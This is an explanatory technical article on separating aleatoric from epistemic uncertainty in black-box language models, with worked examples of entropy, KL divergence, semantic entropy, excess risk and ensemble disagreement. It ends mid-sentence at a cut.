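# Separating epistemic from total uncertainty in black-box language models

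## Two reasons a language model can be uncertain

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text and usually writes its answer by drawing from those probabilities, so asking the same question several times may produce different answers. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to turn this variation, or other signals from a model, into a number showing how much to trust an answer. The number is hard to interpret for language models because their answers can vary for two unrelated reasons. The question may have several valid answers, or the model may not know the answer.

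*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) illustrates this with two medical questions. The first asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, and only insulin is correct. The second asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and the paper lists metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors as plausible but not equally probable answers.

Suppose a model is asked each question ten times. It answers the hormone question with "insulin" six times and "glucagon" four times. A model that had learned the fact would answer "insulin" every time, so the four wrong answers point to a gap in its knowledge. It answers the drug question with "metformin" six times and "a sulfonylurea" four times. This spread may not be a fault, because people with type 2 diabetes differ in which drug suits them, and a specialist who knew nothing about the patient would also hesitate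 between the options. Both splits are six to four, so we can't tell from the counts whether the model lacks knowledge or the question has more than one reasonable answer.

The predictive distribution, p, is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers to a question. The true distribution, p*, is the set of probabilities that each of those answers is correct, or occurs, given the question as asked. The true distribution puts probability 1 on insulin for the hormone question and divides the probability among several drugs for the drug question.

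Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the model's predictions matched p*. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and better knowledge would remove it. Tomov and colleagues attribute epistemic uncertainty to limited training data, an unsuitable form of model and artifacts of the training procedure. Total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Researchers also define epistemic uncertainty in other ways, such as disagreement among plausible models, and these definitions can give different values.

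p* is defined "given the question as asked", so a patient who adds her age, her kidney function and her other medicines is asking a different question, probably one with a narrower p*. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on how a question is worded and what information it includes, and a fuller question can have less of it.

Many users of commercial models have only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read answers but cannot inspect the parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model), the internal activations or the training data. They never observe p* and often have to estimate p from repeated answers, which limits how much they can learn about the model's epistemic uncertainty.

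### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory, all based on a penalty called log loss, turn these definitions into numbers. A predictor assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.11 for 0.9, and about 2.30 for 0.1.

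Entropy, H(p*) = −Σ p*(y) ln p*(y), is the average penalty for a predictor that knows the true distribution and uses it. Cross-entropy, CE(p*, p) = −Σ p*(y) ln p(y), is the average penalty for a predictor that uses p while the answers follow p*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the difference between them, KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(y) ln [p*(y)/p(y)]. It is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. Tomov and colleagues, following earlier work, match each quantity to a kind of uncertainty:

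CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

total = aleatoric + epistemic

Total uncertainty here means expected loss.

One of their test questions is to name one princess in the film *Frozen*. To approximate p*, they counted how often English Wikipedia supports each answer and found 188 cases for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Suppose a model answers "Elsa" with probability 0.9 and "Anna" with probability 0.1. The aleatoric part is −0.67 ln 0.67 − 0.33 ln 0.33, or 0.63. The model's expected loss is −0.67 ln 0.9 − 0.33 ln 0.1, or 0.83. The remaining 0.20 is epistemic because it comes from the model giving Elsa too high a probability, and a better-informed model would avoid this extra loss.

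Keeping the model's prediction at 0.9 and 0.1 and changing only the truth gives the following values.

| True distribution (first answer / second answer) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The entropy of the prediction, H(p), is 0.33 in every row because it depends only on the model's probabilities. But epistemic uncertainty ranges from zero to 2.30, the value for a model that is confident and wrong.

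When a question has a single correct answer, the aleatoric part vanishes and the epistemic part reduces to −ln p(correct answer). A spread-out prediction is then a fair warning sign, because a model that divides its probability among many answers cannot have put much on the right one. A narrow prediction is less reassuring, since the model may have put most of its probability on a wrong answer, though a model that is accurate on average cannot do so often. Tomov and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier evaluations of uncertainty methods used such questions, where the distinction between the two sources hardly arises.

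In the *Frozen* example, "Elsa" and "Anna" are both always correct. The 0.67 in p* is how often texts mention Elsa in that role, and it does not mean that "Elsa" is wrong a third of the time. A model that always answered "Elsa" would never make a mistake, yet its KL divergence from p* would be large because it leaves out Anna. This matters in practice for the drug question, because the share of texts that mention metformin need not equal the share of patients who should take it. The usefulness of an epistemic uncertainty computed from p* therefore depends on what p* is chosen to represent.

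### From sampled text to semantic entropy

The calculations above assume a short list of distinct answers, but a language model produces free text and can express one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and counting strings would treat them as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers that mean the same thing into semantic classes and computes the entropy over those classes, an approach that many later methods have adopted.

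Their procedure first samples several answers to the same question from the model. A second, much smaller model then compares the answers in pairs using natural language inference, which means classifying whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong to the same class only if each implies the other. The comparison includes the question because an answer like "Paris" makes a complete claim only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 generated answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, which contains questions about supplied passages.

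The last step adds up the probabilities of all answers in a class c and takes the entropy of the totals:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, and merging them gives two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The semantic entropy is then 0.33, so most of the original 0.94 came from the choice of wording.

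Their formula uses the probability that the model assigns to each answer. A black-box user who cannot see those probabilities can estimate them by counting sampled answers. If 27 of 30 answers fall into the Paris class, its estimated probability is 0.9. Counts are cruder, since about one in five samples of 30 will not include an answer that the model gives 5% of the time. Sampling settings also matter, because a higher "temperature" makes a model's answers more varied. Tomov and colleagues drew 30 answers per question and left each model at its default settings, to measure it as people ordinarily use it.

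Comparing the sampled classes with a true distribution takes one more step, because the two lists of answers may not match. In an example from Tomov and colleagues, the question is what a fire needs. The true distribution p* gives heat 0.30, fuel 0.34 and oxygen 0.36, while the model's samples give heat 0.4, carbon 0.2 and oxygen 0.4. "Fuel" is missing from the samples, and giving it a probability of zero would make the KL divergence infinite. They therefore assign missing answers a probability of 0.01, which makes the divergence about 1.1, nearly all of it due to fuel. Using 0.001 instead would have raised it to about 1.9. When a model omits a valid answer, the measured epistemic uncertainty therefore depends partly on the small probability chosen for that answer.

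Semantic entropy is the H(p) of the earlier table, computed over meanings. It does not involve the true distribution p*, so it measures the spread of the model's answers and not the model's ignorance. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy of the model's output its total uncertainty. They mention that an epistemic part can be separated from it, but leave that part aside because it is hard to estimate for very large models. Total uncertainty in their sense also differs from the expected loss above. The two are equal when p equals p*, as in the first row of the table, but can differ widely when the model is wrong. In the last row, the entropy of the prediction is 0.33 and the expected loss is 2.30.

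A small spread can also mislead when a question has several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues observed that models tuned to follow instructions gave nearly zero entropy on most questions, including ones of this kind. Such a model names the same drug for type 2 diabetes each time. This consistency is not evidence that the question has only one answer, or that the model has learned how the alternatives compare.

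### What each kind of uncertainty calls for

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) list five ways a system can respond when a question lies beyond the model's knowledge: retrieve documents, call an external tool, spend more computation on reasoning, pass the question to a larger model or decline to answer. All but the last cost time and money, so Chen and colleagues want a system to use them only when the model needs them. Their study covers questions with definite answers, as in factual recall and mathematics, where a single signal of ignorance is enough to decide whether to take one of these steps.

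None of those steps removes the spread in the answers to the question about type 2 diabetes. A search will return the same drugs, and a larger model should give a similar spread. The useful response lists the options with the circumstances that favour each, or asks the user for the missing details. A system that treats every spread as ignorance will search needlessly or refuse a question it could have answered well. The opposite error, treating every spread as a sign of several valid answers, is worse. Such a system would tell a patient that type 1 diabetes is a lack of insulin or of glucagon, presenting a gap in the model's knowledge as a choice between valid answers.

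Leading models differ widely in how often they answer when they should hold back. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall and publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. A few weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

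These rates measure behaviour, not uncertainty. Two models with identical predictive distributions on every question could still score very differently if their developers had trained one to say "I don't know" whenever no answer had a high probability and the other to always attempt an answer. The rate also treats a wrong answer that a model would repeat thirty times out of thirty the same as a wrong answer that was a wild guess.

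## Choosing what to measure: excess risk or disagreement among models

Researchers define epistemic uncertainty in two main ways. Excess risk is how much more loss a model incurs on a question than a perfectly informed predictor would. Disagreement is how much the predictions of several plausible models differ on the same question. The KL divergence between p* and p is an excess risk, whereas the measure researchers most often apply to neural networks is a form of disagreement. The two definitions coincide under strong assumptions but can differ greatly when a model is confident and wrong.

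### Excess risk

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, start from a loss function ℓ, which scores a prediction against the outcome. For a predictor f and an input x (here, a question), the point-wise risk is the average loss over the outcomes y that can occur for that input:

R(f, x) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))], with y drawn from p*

The Bayes predictor, f*, makes this average as small as possible for every input. The loss that it still incurs is the aleatoric uncertainty, A(x) = R(f*, x). The excess risk is the remainder:

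ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Total uncertainty under this definition is R(f, x), an expected loss. The definition does not refer to parameters or training data, so it also applies to black-box models. Calculating the value is harder, because both R and A depend on p*.

Squared loss suits numerical predictions. Let μ be the true mean of the outcomes and σ² their variance, and write the error as y − f = (y − μ) + (μ − f). Squaring this and averaging over y leaves two terms, because y − μ averages to zero and the cross term vanishes:

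R = σ² + (f − μ)²

The best prediction is the true mean μ, the aleatoric part of the risk is σ², and the excess risk is the squared distance from the prediction to μ. Suppose patients stay in hospital for five days on average after an operation, with a standard deviation of two days. A model that predicts eight days has a risk of 4 + 9 = 13, where 4 is the aleatoric part and 9 is the excess risk. A model that predicts five days still has the aleatoric risk of 4.

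Log loss suits predictions that assign probabilities to answers. The risk is then the cross-entropy CE(p*, p). The Bayes predictor outputs p* and still has a risk of H(p*), the entropy of p*. Subtracting this leaves KL(p*‖p) as the excess risk. Tomov and colleagues use this split for whole answers, and *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to each token (a word or piece of a word). The paper replaces the unknown p* with the output of the same model under an ideal prompt. Finding that prompt is infeasible, so the paper bounds the divergence using the model's internal activations, which a black-box user cannot read.

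The size of the excess risk depends on the loss. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, work out the split for several loss functions. Suppose that a question has two possible answers with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and that a model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Their formulas then give these values:

| Loss function | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total (expected loss) |
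|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |
| Brier score (squared errors in the probabilities, summed over answers) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Zero-one loss (1 if the most probable answer is wrong) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The model is overconfident, but it ranks the answers correctly. Its overconfidence hurts someone who bets according to the stated probabilities but not someone who acts only on the top answer, so the epistemic part is zero under zero-one loss.

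The entropy of the model's prediction, which researchers also call total uncertainty, is only 0.325 nats. Subtracting the true aleatoric part would give a negative epistemic uncertainty (0.325 − 0.611 = −0.286). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) recommends keeping three quantities apart: the model's predictive uncertainty (0.325 here), its predictive performance (0.765) and the dispersion of the data (0.611). A user who sees only the model's answers can estimate the predictive uncertainty directly but needs information about the truth to estimate the other two.

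The divergence can also be measured in either direction. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) draw answers from the model and score them by their probability under the truth, which replaces KL(p*‖p) with KL(p‖p*). KL(p*‖p) is large when the model leaves out a valid answer, and KL(p‖p*) is large when the model gives an answer that the truth does not support. For the question about a princess in *Frozen*, a model that always says "Elsa" has an infinite KL(p*‖p) because it never says "Anna", but its KL(p‖p*) is only −ln 0.67, or 0.40. KL(p‖p*) therefore fits the everyday idea of a hallucination better. However, on questions with one correct answer, any probability on a wrong answer makes it infinite, whether the model gives that answer 1% of the time or 99%.

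### Limited data and limited models

A model can fall short of the Bayes predictor because it learned from too little data, or because no setting of its parameters could represent the truth. Let h be the predictor that a learner actually produces and h* the best predictor available in its model class, meaning the set of functions that it can represent. Excess risk then splits into two parts:

ER(h, x) = [R(h, x) − R(h*, x)] + [R(h*, x) − R(f*, x)]

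*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), like the work of Lahlou and colleagues, calls the gap between h and h* "approximation uncertainty", which shrinks with more data, and the gap between h* and f* "model uncertainty", which shrinks with a better model class. When the class does not contain f*, statisticians call the model misspecified.

A small example shows both parts. Suppose that the true outcome is x² without noise, that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that the learner can only fit straight lines. The best line under squared loss is flat, at a height of 1/3. At x = 1 it predicts 0.33 when the truth is 1, so its excess risk there is 0.44, which more data cannot remove. A learner with few data points might instead fit a flat line at 0.5, whose excess risk at x = 1 is only 0.25. The approximation part is then negative at that input, because h*,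 the best line on average, is not the best at every input. The split is therefore easier to interpret when averaged over many inputs than for a single question.

Some researchers object to calling the model part epistemic. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) argues that excess risk has a floor above zero when the model class is fixed, whereas researchers usually expect epistemic uncertainty to be fully reducible. The paper concedes that the floor may not matter when only the ranking of inputs counts. That holds if the floor is about the same everywhere, but the straight line's floor is 0.44 at x = 1 and 0.11 at x = 0. The objection matters less for users of a commercial language model, who cannot retrain it but can reduce either part by switching to a better model or supplying a document that contains the answer.

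### Disagreement among plausible models

The disagreement definition starts from the observation that a single probability does not show how certain that probability is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is certain one day that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day roughly guesses 20% from few data. A collection of models can show this difference if each model is compatible with the data and their predictions differ more where the data are less informative.

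Bayesian statistics supplies such a collection as a posterior distribution, which weights each setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data and prior assumptions. A cheaper substitute is a deep ensemble, for which developers train the same network several times from different random starting points. Let p₁ to p_M be the predictions of the M members and p̄ their average. The divergence of one member from the average is

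KL(p_m‖p̄) = −H(p_m) − Σ p_m(y) ln p̄(y)

Averaging over the members turns the last term into H(p̄), because the average of the p_m is p̄. Rearranging gives the mutual information decomposition:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ KL(p_m‖p̄)

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction equals the members' average entropy plus their disagreement. The disagreement is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, or how much one would expect to learn about which member is right by observing the answer. Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric and the disagreement as epistemic. The reasoning, set out in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), is that fixing one hypothesis removes the doubt about which hypothesis is true, so the remaining entropy must be aleatoric.

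Suppose one member gives two answers probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.82 and 0.18. Their average is 0.9 and 0.1, the same prediction as before, with an entropy of 0.325. The members' own entropies are 0.098 and 0.471, which average 0.285, so disagreement between the members accounts for the remaining 0.040.

An ensemble of one model has zero disagreement, whatever the model predicts. Sampling thirty answers from one language model does not change this, because the answers all come from the same predictive distribution. A user with black-box access to one model therefore has to create variation in some other way, for example by querying other models.

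### When disagreement equals excess risk

The expected excess risk equals the mutual information if one ensemble member is exactly right, each member is equally likely to be the right one, and a forecaster who does not know which it is predicts p̄. The forecaster's expected log loss is then H(p̄), while someone who knew the right member would have an expected loss equal to the average of the H(p_m). The expected excess risk is the difference between these two losses, which is also the formula for the mutual information.

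*Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (Futami, Iwata and colleagues, 2022) proves this equality for approximate Bayesian models and calls the quantity the Bayesian excess risk. So mutual information is an excess risk calculated as if the model's own beliefs were correct. Under squared loss, the Bayesian excess risk equals the variance of the members' predictions.

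Kotelevskii and Panov show that it is also only one of several such calculations. Excess risk compares the true distribution with a prediction. A researcher who doesn't know the true distribution can replace it with either each ensemble member in turn or the members' average, and can use the same two options for the prediction. For the two-member ensemble above, the four combinations give the following values under log loss.

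| Stand-in for the truth | Prediction | Name of the measure | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member | Each member | Expected pairwise KL divergence | 0.095 |
| Each member | Average | Mutual information | 0.040 |
| Average | Each member | Reverse mutual information | 0.055 |
| Average | Average | None | 0 |

If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the excess risk of the average prediction is 0.154, higher than all four estimates. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the excess risk is zero, and the first three estimates are too high. The ensemble is the same in both cases. Kotelevskii and Panov therefore conclude that none of these estimates is an upper or lower bound on the true excess risk, and that none is best for every input.

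This does not contradict Futami and colleagues, who describe the variance and the mutual information as lower bounds on excess risk, because their result concerns the average excess risk of the individual members and assumes that the model class is correct. In the hospital example, suppose that two members predict seven and nine days when the true mean is five. Their excess risks are 4 and 16, with an average of 10. The average prediction of eight days has an excess risk of 9, and the variance of the members is 1. Under squared loss, the members' average excess risk always equals the excess risk of the average prediction plus the variance, so the variance cannot exceed the members' average excess risk. The variance does not bound the excess risk of the average prediction, which is the prediction that the ensemble actually makes. For log loss, the bound on the members' average excess risk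 is looser and needs further assumptions.

### An ensemble that agrees on a wrong answer

Suppose five models answer the question about type 1 diabetes, and each gives "glucagon" a probability of 0.95 and "insulin" 0.05. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 0.20, so the disagreement is zero. By this decomposition, the uncertainty is small and entirely aleatoric. But the question has one correct answer, insulin, so the aleatoric part is actually zero and the excess risk is −ln 0.05, or 3.00. The decomposition overstates the aleatoric part by 0.20 and understates the epistemic part by 3.00.

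Alamri and colleagues derive an identity that isolates what is missing. They draw an answer from a randomly chosen member, score it by its log loss under the true distribution, and show that the expected score has three parts:

expected score = KL(p̄‖p*) + disagreement + average entropy

The first part, called grounding, measures how far the average prediction is from the truth, and is the only one of the three that involves p*. Researchers can therefore compute the other two, which make up the standard decomposition, without knowing any correct answers, but they cannot use them to detect an error that all members share.

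Misspecification is one cause of shared errors. In the x² example, straight lines trained on unlimited data all become the flat line at 1/3, so an ensemble of them has zero disagreement everywhere, although its predictions are wrong almost everywhere. If each member also estimates a constant level of noise, its estimate will include the misfit, giving a variance of about 0.09 when the true noise is zero. Lahlou and colleagues demonstrate a similar failure with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a curve together with a standard deviation at each point. They fitted one to points at both ends of an interval, and its error band failed to enclose the true curve in the middle. After they added five more points, the standard deviation fell almost to zero everywhere, so it gave no reason to collect data in the middle, where the first fit had been badly overconfident.

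*JUCAL* (2026) defends the ensemble approach. It accepts that ensembles from too narrow a model class count their misfit as aleatoric uncertainty, but argues that this inconsistency disappears once the models are expressive enough. This is a fair answer for the straight lines, and large neural networks can represent very complicated functions. However, Lahlou and colleagues point out that training does not use all of this capacity, because computation is limited, training is stopped early and the usual training methods tend to favour some solutions over others.

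Expressive models can also agree for reasons unrelated to their capacity. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), the members of a deep ensemble disagree only because of randomness in the training procedure. They all learn from the same data, so none of them learns a fact that is missing from it.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which disagreement among models fails even though the model class is correct. A hidden fair coin determines the label at location B. All the training data come from location A, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin, so the best prediction at B is 50/50. Because the label at B is fixed, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, and it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

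A Bayesian who lists the two possible states of the coin has two hypotheses, each giving one answer with certainty, and the mutual information is 0.69, the correct value. A well-trained neural network instead learns to predict 50/50, and so does every other member of the ensemble, so the members don't disagree. Young proves that this collapse occurs when training leads every member to the best available prediction, a setting that covers models trained to learn from examples in their prompt. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value did not change. The disagreement definition therefore works only if the members represent different ways the world could be, rather than being copies of a model that has already averaged over those possibilities.

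### Objections to disagreement as a measure of ignorance

Even with an ideal collection of hypotheses, critics doubt that mutual information measures ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) test it against properties they think any such measure should have. They consider a yes-or-no outcome and measure in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1. A learner with no knowledge might treat every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. The remaining 0.72 bits, the average entropy, count as aleatoric even though the learner has seen no data.

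Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner who is sure that the outcome is fixed but does not know which outcome it is. That learner has ruled out every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and so knows more than the first learner. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

The link to excess risk suggests an answer to this objection. Mutual information is the expected increase in loss from not knowing which hypothesis is true. In the first case, a fully informed predictor would still face an average entropy of 0.72 bits, so ignorance adds only 0.28 bits to the loss. In the second, a fully informed predictor would never be wrong, so ignorance accounts for the whole loss. Mutual information is a sensible measure of this added loss, although it does not rank learners by how much they know.

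Another of their objections is that mutual information changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Two members that give an answer probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a disagreement of 0.020 nats. Two members that give it 0.79 and 0.99 are just as far apart, but their disagreement is 0.062. Wimmer and colleagues expect a measure of epistemic uncertainty to depend on the spread alone. Alamri and colleagues trace the effect to log loss, under which a change in probability matters more near 0 or 1. For small spreads, mutual information is approximately

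variance of the members' probabilities / [2μ(1 − μ)]

where μ is now the average probability. They prove that only quadratic losses, such as squared loss, give a disagreement that ignores such shifts. For yes-or-no outcomes, those losses cannot also impose an unlimited penalty on predictions that the truth makes nearly impossible. A researcher has to decide which property matters more, and the shift is a consequence of that decision and not a mistake in the formula.

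The objection to adding epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is harder to answer. Wimmer and colleagues argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any learning. If they share a scale, subtracting one from the other then gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is noisy. The average entropy is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, and that estimate depends on what the learner does not yet know. Their experiments with image classifiers show this effect. When they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell in three out of four cases, although the true noise stayed the same. When they reduced the images to as few as 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low.

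Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. "Epistemic uncertainty" has meant the entropy of the model's parameters, the mutual information, and the amount by which the predictive entropy would fall if the model received unlimited new data. They prove that mutual information estimates this last quantity under certain conditions, and show in simple simulations that the estimate can be far off when the model has seen few data. They also observe that in some earlier experiments, it would have been more accurate than this estimate to assume that all the predictive entropy would eventually disappear. They would drop the two-way split and ask how much a specified way of gathering data is expected to reduce uncertainty. This is close to the missing-data view, which defines epistemic uncertainty by the observations that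 one has not yet seen.

Young's coin makes this complaint precise. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. More data from location A will never reveal the coin, so the uncertainty at B is not epistemic by that definition, although all of it counts as epistemic under mutual information. One observation from B would remove it. Defenders can say that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts this but replies that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. This matters in practice for language models, because a model can learn a company's unpublished sales figures from one internal document but not from more ordinary web text.

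Alamri and colleagues report that Sale and co-authors (2026) defend the distinction itself and blame such failures on particular mathematical frameworks. The two-way split under excess risk partly supports that position, since it remains exact in every example above, including the coin and the ensemble that answers "glucagon". However, it assumes access to p*, which the competing measures were meant to do without.

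### What each definition is good for

Excess risk is the better standard for judging an answer or testing an estimator because it counts confident errors in full. Estimating it requires either a reference distribution p* or a set of questions with known answers, which Lahlou and colleagues use to predict the error on new questions. If the chosen p* is flawed, the resulting estimate of excess risk will be too.

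Disagreement can be measured without knowing the correct answers, and its best-established use is in active learning, where a system selects examples for a person to label. A popular rule called BALD picks the examples with the highest mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD led to better models than picking examples by predictive entropy, even where entropy was the better estimator of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They attribute this to the fact that mutual information tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is what matters when a system chooses a few examples at a time. High disagreement is also a useful warning of error, since models that contradict each other on a question with one answer cannot all be right. Low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right, because they can share errors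 as well as knowledge.

The evidence on detecting unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Kotelevskii and Panov trained ensembles of 20 image classifiers and measured how often an unfamiliar image received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, where 50% is chance. For classifiers trained on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, disagreement measures reached 87.8% on blurred versions of those photographs, against 84.4% for aleatoric uncertainty estimates. For classifiers trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR100 and tested on pictures of house numbers, the aleatoric estimates did better, at 84.9% against 74.0% for disagreement. A house number belongs to none of the 100 classes, so no meaningful p* exists over them, and the ensemble members are a poor substitute for one.

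A system that only has to flag answers likely to be wrong can use total uncertainty without separating out the epistemic part. When Kotelevskii and Panov used the scores to find misclassified images in a deliberately mislabelled version of CIFAR10, estimates of total uncertainty reached 81.0%, the same as the aleatoric estimates, while disagreement reached 74.4%. A system needs the epistemic part when it has to choose between searching for a fact and presenting several valid answers, but disagreement captures that part only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

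## Checking what can be recovered without parameters or training data

Excess risk compares a model's prediction p with the true distribution p*, but a black-box user observes only p. Tomov and colleagues prove that no summary of p, such as its entropy or its highest probability, can track the distance between p and p* unless the user already knows something about p*.

### One prediction, two possible truths

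Take a question with K possible answers, where K is at least 2, and any prediction p over them. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that p* equals p. Then KL(p*‖p) is zero, and the model has no epistemic uncertainty.
2. Suppose instead that only one answer is correct, and that it is the answer with the lowest predicted probability, p_min. Then KL(p*‖p) = −ln p_min.
3. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the lowest of them is at most 1/K. It follows that −ln p_min is at least ln K.
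4. An estimator that takes only p as its input returns the same number in both cases, although the epistemic uncertainty is zero in one case and at least ln K in the other.

For a model that splits its answers 0.5/0.5, the epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the two answers really are equally probable, 0.13 if the true split is 0.75/0.25, and 0.693 if only one answer is right. The epistemic uncertainty can range from 0 to −ln p_min, where p_min is the lowest probability the model gives to any answer. This range is narrowest for an even split and grows as the model becomes more confident. For a prediction of 0.99/0.01, it is 0 to 4.61.

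Drawing more answers from the model gives a better estimate of its answer distribution p, but no evidence about the truth. If p is 0.6/0.4, ten samples estimate the 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.15, and a thousand samples reduce that to about 0.015. All the samples come from p, however, so their probability is the same whatever the truth is.

Observed outcomes carry information about p*, but a single outcome carries little. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) uses simulated worlds in which p* can be calculated exactly, and describes cases from these worlds in short memos that omit some relevant facts. One memo describes a paper under peer review whose exact probability of acceptance is 0.86. If the reviewers reject it, a model that predicted 0.86 has a log loss of 1.97, while a model that predicted 0.5 has a log loss of only 0.69 and looks better. But the prediction of 0.86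 has zero excess risk, while the prediction of 0.5 has an excess risk of 0.29.

The result extends to ensembles. If two models each assign probability 1 to a different answer, their disagreement is maximal, yet their average of 0.5/0.5 may match the true answer distribution exactly. Tomov and colleagues conclude that high disagreement does not imply high epistemic uncertainty when a question may have several answers.

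The proof covers only functions of p for one question. A user can also reword the question, ask for reasons or argue against the model's answer, and the replies contain information that p does not. A similar argument still applies, because if the truth were different but the model were the same, its replies would not change. The same holds for someone who can read every parameter. Any estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on a link between the model and the truth, which has to come from an assumption or outside evidence.

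Training supplies one such link, since a model that has learned from good data should rarely be as far from the truth as the proof allows. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied this link in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, without reasoning first, they were nearly always calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. They attribute this result to the training objective. If a model were right on only 60% of those questions, lowering its confidence would reduce its log loss, and training should already have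 made such an easy improvement.

Calibration, however, concerns averages over many questions. Dai and colleagues point out that a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall rate is also calibrated. If half of all yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", a program that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, although its epistemic uncertainty is 0.693 on every question with a definite answer. *ProbabilityBench* can be used to detect such a predictor only because it has the exact probability for each case.

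There is also reason to expect large errors on questions with many valid answers. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder for a model to learn. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may therefore rise together, so establishing that a question is ambiguous does not establish that the model understands it.

### Questions with exactly one right answer

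A user can learn more about epistemic uncertainty if they know that a question has exactly one right answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then −ln p(correct answer), and Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems that relate it to the entropy of the prediction.

The theorem for high entropy is a guarantee. Choose a threshold δ, and let α be the highest probability that any prediction with an entropy of at least δ can give to a single answer. The correct answer cannot have a probability above α, so

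EU ≥ −ln α whenever H(p) ≥ δ

where EU is the epistemic uncertainty. With two possible answers and a threshold of 0.5, α is 0.80 and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.22. With ten possible answers, the same threshold gives an α of 0.91 and a minimum of only 0.09, because a little probability spread over nine wrong answers adds a lot of entropy. The guarantee also covers ensembles, whose disagreement can never exceed the entropy of their average prediction. On single-answer questions, high disagreement therefore does imply high epistemic uncertainty.

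For low entropy, the theorem gives only a probability, and it depends on the model's average log loss L over the questions. Let δ be at most ln 2, and let γ be the lowest value that the top probability can take when the entropy is at most δ. Then

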